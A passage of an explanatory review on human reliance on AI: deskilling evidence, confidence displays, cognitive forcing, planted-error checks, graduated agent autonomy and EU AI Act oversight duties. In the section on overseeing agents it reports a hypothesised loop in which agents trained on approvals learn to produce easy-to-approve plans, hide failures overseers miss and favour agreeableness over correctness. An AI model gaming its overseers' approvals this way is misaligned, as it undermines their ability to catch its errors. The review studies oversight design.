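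The best-known evidence of learning at work comes from *Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025). They studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and agents could use or ignore them. With it, agents resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on such tools, reports that newer and less skilled agents benefited most, while the most skilled and experienced gained little.

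During outages, when the assistant gave no suggestions, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it. The gain was larger among those who had followed its suggestions more closely. They seem to have learned from the replies they had read and sent. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes the results as consistent with the assistant spreading the best agents' methods to the rest. New agents would otherwise have seen few of those methods. The programmers who used AI to learn Trio, by contrast, gave up the practice that would have taught them.

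An outage of the assistant is a useful test because nobody chooses when it happens. But new agents get faster with experience anyway, so they should be compared with equally experienced agents who never had the assistant. Outages are also too short to show how much an agent would remember after months without suggestions. The results for beginners are weak evidence about experts. *Generative AI in Action* itself reports an experiment in Alibaba's customer service where the assistant disrupted the work of the top performers.

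Evidence on older tools is also mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' problem-solving. They also cite research in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline in it over three years. The difference may be that a student with a calculator still decides what to calculate, while a navigation system can leave its user with very little to decide, as can a chatbot that writes the whole answer. However, Margondai and colleagues treat the idea that generative AI will do more harm than earlier tools as a hypothesis with limited support.

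### When the gain outweighs the loss

An organisation may accept some loss of skill if the machine improves the work enough while it is running. Suppose that assistance raises performance by *g* when it is present, that people do worse by *l* when it is absent, and that it is absent for a share *q* of the time. Then

average change = (1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *l*

which is positive as long as

*q* < *g* / (*g* + *l*)

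Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about 8 percentage points. The Polish doctors lost 6 points when they worked without AI. With these figures, the average detection rate would break even if 8/14, or 57 per cent, of examinations took place without AI. In the Budzyń study, the share was 47 per cent after AI was introduced. At that share, the average rate would rise by about 1.4 points, although patients examined without AI would be worse off than before.

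This doesn't show that the Polish clinics gained, because the 8 points come from other doctors and patients. The inexperienced doctors in Norway gained 7.6 points with AI and showed no clear loss afterwards, so by this rule AI would be a net benefit for them at almost any share. The experienced doctors gained nothing, so even a small loss of skill would leave them worse off overall.

The share of time without the machine should also include times when it is running but wrong, because the operator must then rely on their own skill alone. And *l* may grow as *q* shrinks. Doctors who work without AI only once a year may have lost much more skill by then than doctors who get regular practice by doing so every other day.

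Averages can make even a total loss of skill look harmless. Suppose a clinic has AI for 99 per cent of its examinations, and its doctors can no longer find any adenomas without it. The clinic's average detection rate would still rise by about 7.6 points from 28.4 per cent. The loss of skill might be acceptable if the clinic could postpone examinations whenever the AI was down.

A pilot can't postpone a landing. Suppose an autopilot brings a benefit of 8 units on each flight where it works but fails on one flight in 1,000, and the pilots' lost skill makes that failure worse by 10,000 units. Over 1,000 flights the airline gains 7,992 units and loses 10,000. The break-even failure rate is now 0.08 per cent, or about one flight in 1,250. The rule still works, but only for someone who knows how much harm the rare failure does, and ordinary flights give little information about that. A researcher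 who followed 500 flights would have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no failure, and would then report a benefit of 8 units per flight. Failures also tend to happen in difficult conditions, as with Air France 447, so a test of unaided skill on a calm day may greatly understate the loss.

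## Which designs, training and rules keep reliance in check

An airline that wants its pilots to cope with a rare autopilot failure can change the cockpit displays, the training, or the rules on when the pilot or the autopilot flies. Each of these changes can affect three outcomes: whether people follow the machine when they should (appropriate reliance), how well the person and machine do together (team performance), and how well the person does alone (skill without the machine). Improving one can harm another. If a clinic switched off its AI every second day, its doctors would stay in practice, but half its patients would lose the AI's help. Few studies measure all three.

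### Showing how sure the machine is

A machine can show people how likely it is to be right in each case. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation. A model made the same predictions. Some participants also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. Participants earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two cents for each wrong one.

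Seeing the model's confidence figures helped people trust it more when it was more likely to be right, but this was not enough to make their decisions more accurate. In a second experiment, explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect on how well people calibrated their trust.

Better calibration may not help if people do badly on the same cases as the machine. Suppose a model is right on 95 per cent of 70 easy cases and 60 per cent of 30 hard ones. Someone who always follows it gets 84.5 of the 100 right on average. If a confidence display leads them to follow the model only on the easy cases, where it is most reliable, and decide the hard ones themselves, they get 89 right if they are 75 per cent accurate on the hard cases, but only 81.5 if they are 50 per cent accurate.

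The participants had little information that the model lacked. Some knew one fact that their version of the model did not use, the person's marital status, but leaving it out lowered the model's accuracy only from 84 to 83 per cent. A doctor who has examined the patient may have much more to add. The researchers had also checked that the model's confidence matched how often it was right. A display that overstated the model's chance of being right would encourage over-reliance.

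### Explanations and warnings that adapt

Many early experiments found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the model was usually much better than the people. In one experiment on deceptive reviews, cited in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with help, while the model alone was right 87 per cent of the time. Anything that persuaded people to follow the model more often would have raised their scores.

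Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the machine and people were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged beer or book reviews, or answered the law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. On all three tasks, explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions compared with showing only the machine's confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept the machine's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

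Highlighting only the words that supported the machine's answer could lead people to stop reading at a review's cheerful opening and miss its negative ending. In a pilot experiment, explanations increased over-reliance less when the display also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer. The researchers then designed an *adaptive explanation*, which showed one side when the machine was confident and both sides when it was not. People showed signs of agreeing with the machine more appropriately, but team performance did not improve significantly.

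The adaptive explanation changes with the machine's uncertainty, not with the operator's behaviour. A warning could instead appear only when the operator seems to be relying too much on the machine, but it would depend on an uncertain estimate of their trust. Suppose an operator over-relies in 50 of 1,000 decisions. A warning that appears in 80 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the others would be right 40 times and wrong 95 times, so the operator might soon ignore it.

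A more recent test also found little benefit from explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy rose substantially when they saw the answer, to 49.8 per cent. After the explanation it was 48.8 per cent, even though their confidence had increased. The researchers had told them that the system had been about 76 per cent accurate in the past. If that held for these questions, people would have done much better by always following it. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the explanations.

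None of these experiments measured people's later skill without the machine.

### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* makes people think about a case before they can accept the machine's answer. They may have to record their own answer first, wait before seeing the machine's, or ask to see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that these measures reduced over-reliance significantly more than explaining the machine's recommendations did.

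The researchers found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and preferred it. People with a high *need for cognition*, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking, benefited disproportionately. Those who dislike such effort may need the protection more but gain less from it. The experiment measured reliance and performance with the AI, so it can't show whether cognitive forcing preserves skill.

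Having people record their own answer before seeing the machine's may also change how much they rely on the machine without helping them choose when to rely on it. This happened in an experiment on predicting arrests that Guo and colleagues reanalysed.

Forced pauses also take time. If a programmer gets 200 permission requests a day and each pause takes 15 seconds, the pauses add up to 50 minutes. Restricting them to the 20 riskiest requests would cut this to five minutes, but would not protect against a dangerous request that the software had classed as routine. If the pauses are too annoying, users may turn the requests off, as many users of Claude Code already do.

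### Telling people how they use an assistant

Designers can try to preserve users' skill by restricting the help an assistant gives, as with the mathematics chatbot that gave students hints instead of answers. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that such restrictions can discourage weaker students and that users may find ways around them. They tested whether *metacognitive feedback*, which prompts people to think about their own thinking, would help without any restriction.

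In August 2026, 704 adults in Britain practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. Most could use a language-model assistant during practice. It offered guidance at first but gave the complete answer to anyone who explicitly asked for it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups:

| Group | Complete answers requested | Practice score | Test score without AI |
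|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 68% | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| Assistant and reward | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and reward | 10% | 78% | 64% |

After each problem, the feedback described how the person had just used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding in the next problems. It did not tell them how much help to request. In the reward groups, a correct answer earned ten points if the person had worked alone or asked only for guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no monetary value.

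Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00). It also raised the odds of a correct answer in the final test by about half (odds ratio 1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33). The reward had no significant effect on either. People given only the reward used the assistant less than people given neither reward nor feedback. But they asked for the complete answer on 63 per cent of the problems where they used it, compared with 51 per cent for people given only feedback.

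Feedback seems mainly to have interrupted the habit of asking for complete answers. About as many people asked for at least one complete answer with feedback alone as with the assistant only. But after asking for one, people without feedback asked for another on the next problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for those with feedback.

The evidence for a benefit is fairly weak. The researchers had planned one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, and neither result would have been significant at the usual 5 per cent level in a two-sided test. Together, the two feedback groups scored about 5.5 percentage points higher than the two matching groups without feedback, or a third of a question on a six-question test. They did about as well as people who had never had an assistant, so even with feedback, the assistant did not help people learn.

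The assistant alone did no significant harm, perhaps because people had to ask for complete answers and fewer than 40 per cent ever did. Feedback might matter more with an assistant that gives answers by default, though people might also find the feedback easier to ignore. The test came immediately after practice, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts. Maier and colleagues measured performance with the assistant and skill without it, but they didn't design the assistant to give wrong answers, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether people rely too much on bad advice.

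### Practising with failures and without the machine

Trainers can show operators how a machine fails before it fails at work. In the earlier example of a running count, the operator stopped finding checks worthwhile after 78 successes. If the operator had first noticed two failures in training, this would have taken 236 successes. The effect still wears off, and would do so quickly if the machine completed hundreds of tasks a day.

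The failures in training also need to resemble the ones at work. An operator who has seen the tunnel robot stuck against a wall may not recognise when it makes a bad choice at a junction. If operators learn only that the robot fails, they may trust it less in every situation instead of learning when to check it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether people catch them. This would remind operators that errors occur and measure the share they catch, which an approval rate doesn't show. But it takes many planted errors to assess one person. If an operator catches 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. At one planted error per 500 requests, a programmer with 100 requests a day would take 100 working days to see 20. An employer could assess a whole team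 sooner by pooling its members' results.

Practice without the machine is meant to keep people able to do the work and judge the machine's results. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task unaided. Evidence from aviation suggests choosing the exercises carefully. Flying by hand near an airport on a clear day would give pilots little practice at the mental tasks that pilots struggled with in the study by Casner and colleagues, or at the high-altitude manual flying that the co-pilots of Air France 447 had not trained for.

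Practising without AI on real cases can cause more missed detections than it prevents. Suppose AI raises a clinic's detection rate by 8 percentage points but is unavailable for 2 per cent of examinations, and in those, doctors' detection rate is 6 points lower if they haven't practised. The average gain without practice is 7.7 points (0.98 × 8 − 0.02 × 6). If doctors also work unaided in another 10 per cent of examinations, and this fully preserves their skill, the gain falls to 7.0 points (0.88 × 8). Practising on recorded examinations would avoid most of this loss. The calculation leaves out the possibility that practice helps doctors notice the AI's mistakes.

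Some skills may no longer be worth preserving. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. According to Chehade, the technology improved until surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery. This is one surgeon's account of how things turned out over 15 to 20 years, and a hospital deciding what to teach now doesn't know which complications future machines will handle.

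In a joint framework, the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society ask doctors to help define which tasks they must keep, without trying to preserve every task they do today. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* contrasts the framework with an opinion article in the medical journal *JAMA*, which predicts that AI alone will probably do better at the mental work of medicine than doctors with or without AI. The head of an AI health company and a technology investor helped write the article, and they may profit if others believe its prediction. If the prediction is right, doctors will need their skills mainly for outages and for cases outside the AI's competence. The article also predicts that deskilling will widen the gap between doctors and AI, but that would result partly from decisions about training.

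### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make these problems worse. Someone who uses an agent also has to supervise it by following its plans, choice of tools and intermediate results, which it produces faster than a person can read. People therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. The agent also does the work that would have kept their knowledge fresh, so they become less able to supervise it.

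They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train or evaluate an agent by treating approval as a sign of success, a tired overseer's careless approvals count in the agent's favour. The agent may then learn to produce confident summaries and simple-looking plans that are easy to approve, which would make careful review even less likely. It might also learn which failures people are unlikely to notice.

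The feedback loop is a plausible risk, but the paper does not demonstrate it. It is a position paper with no new experiment, and the evidence for the loop's steps is uneven. Experiments support the claims about over-reliance and about learners who let an assistant do the work. The evidence that experienced people lose skills is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed. The paper also cites early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that they would be worse at supervising an agent. A direct test would follow overseers for months and compare the share of planted errors they caught with the share caught by similar people who had not been supervising agents.

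Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often. This is weak evidence against the argument, because it doesn't show that these users catch more of the agent's harmful actions.

The proposed remedies address different causes of overreliance. *Strategic friction* includes having operators record their own decision before seeing the agent's, answer questions such as what evidence would change their mind, and explicitly verify a consequential action before the agent takes it. These measures may help operators who approve actions out of habit, but not those who lack the knowledge to judge them. Enforced breaks may help with tiredness but can't restore a skill that has faded over months.

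Rotation can mean moving people between different tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Only the second kind gives them practice at the work they supervise. Changing overseers also takes time, because the new person has to work out what is going on. Bainbridge's plant operators arrived early to do this. If overseers changed every 30 minutes to keep their attention fresh, and each needed a 15-minute overlap with the previous one, the organisation would need 50 per cent more staff hours.

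Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether people review faster or disagree less over time. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. For example, an employee could leave a request on the screen for 20 seconds without reading it. Faster review can also be a sign of skill, so employers would need to know how many errors people catch as well as their speed.

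Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise as its plan unfolds. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The difference in workload is real, but their reply doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm to people's abilities is.

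Another objection is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, but argues that explanations can increase misplaced trust, as Bansal and colleagues found, and that no interface can fully prevent approval fatigue during long sessions. However, an automatic check that removes most requests might reduce that fatigue a good deal, and the paper recommends such checks for matters that don't need human judgement. The remaining requests would probably be harder, so people would still need to know the work.

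The last objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would require, and that training on users' preferences could reward agents for being agreeable instead of correct. These are good reasons to keep some form of oversight now, but not necessarily to have a person review each action.

### Granting authority one skill at a time

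An organisation can also require an agent to earn more freedom. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a separate level of authority for each skill, so that an agent might send routine appointment reminders by itself but only draft replies to complaints.

| Level | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Watches and produces nothing | Guides the learning |
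| Sandbox | Drafts in isolation | Reviews every draft |
| Draft | Prepares work for use | Approves it before it takes effect |
| Autonomous | Acts under continuous monitoring | Intervenes in exceptional cases |

After the observation stage, an agent is promoted only if people correct it less often than they did three review periods earlier and the correction rate is below a set limit. If the organisation has a validated way to score quality, enough of the agent's work must also pass. A person must then authorise the promotion. The agent is demoted automatically if corrections become too frequent or it encounters cases that differ too much from familiar ones.

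The main weakness is that people may correct an agent less because they have stopped checking. Suppose an agent always makes errors in 12 per cent of its work. At first its reviewer catches 90 per cent of them, so the correction rate is 10.8 per cent. Later the reviewer catches only 30 per cent, so the rate falls to 3.6 per cent. The agent would seem to have improved and might be promoted. Weber and Taneja recognise this problem and recommend planting errors from time to time. If the reviewer caught only 30 per cent of the planted errors, the organisation could estimate the true error rate as 3.6 ÷ 0.3, or 12 per cent.

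A short record is also weak evidence about rare failures. If a careful reviewer finds no errors in 50 pieces of work, the true error rate could still be nearly 6 per cent. The reviewer would need to check about 3,000 pieces without finding an error to be reasonably sure that the rate was below one in 1,000. Where failures are rare but disastrous, people may therefore need to approve an agent's work long after it appears competent.

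When an agent is automatically demoted, its work returns to people who may not have done it for months, which is the problem Bainbridge described in factories. An organisation that promotes an agent would need to keep its staff in practice at the work it hands over, or have another way to stop that work safely.

Weber and Taneja, who both work for the company Pheo, tested parts of their system with 40 to 60 prompts per condition. One language model produced the answers and another scored them. The trial didn't measure people's reliance on the agent, their performance with it or their skill without it, so the case for graduated autonomy is based mainly on reasoning.

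### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system. Most of these requirements apply as far as they are appropriate and proportionate.

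Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Authority matters because an employee who recognises that a recommendation is wrong may still be unable to reject it if a manager has to approve every exception.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force that July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover a Patriot battery. Cars and aircraft come mainly under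 their own safety laws.

Knowing about automation bias may not protect overseers much. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians who had taken a course on AI still diagnosed less accurately with flawed advice than with correct advice. The oversight articles also don't require an organisation to measure what share of wrong outputs its overseers catch, so it could train its staff and give them a stop button without knowing whether they would use it when they should.

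Article 14 also sets no minimum time for a decision. It requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context, so designers have to work out a time budget themselves. Suppose a recruiter receives 60 AI recommendations an hour and needs six minutes to check one properly. They can check ten, so the other 50 get no real review even if the recruiter clicks "approve" on each. The employer could hire more reviewers, slow the process down or have the system refer only the most doubtful cases. With referral, the employer would also need to check a random sample of the rest, because the system may give a wrong recommendation a high confidence rating.

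Recruitment can usually wait, so an employer can meet the duty by spending more time or money. When harm could occur within seconds, more staff may not help, and a stop button does not give effective control to someone who can't press it in time. The designer would have to detect the danger sooner, limit what the machine can do, or make it stop safely by default.
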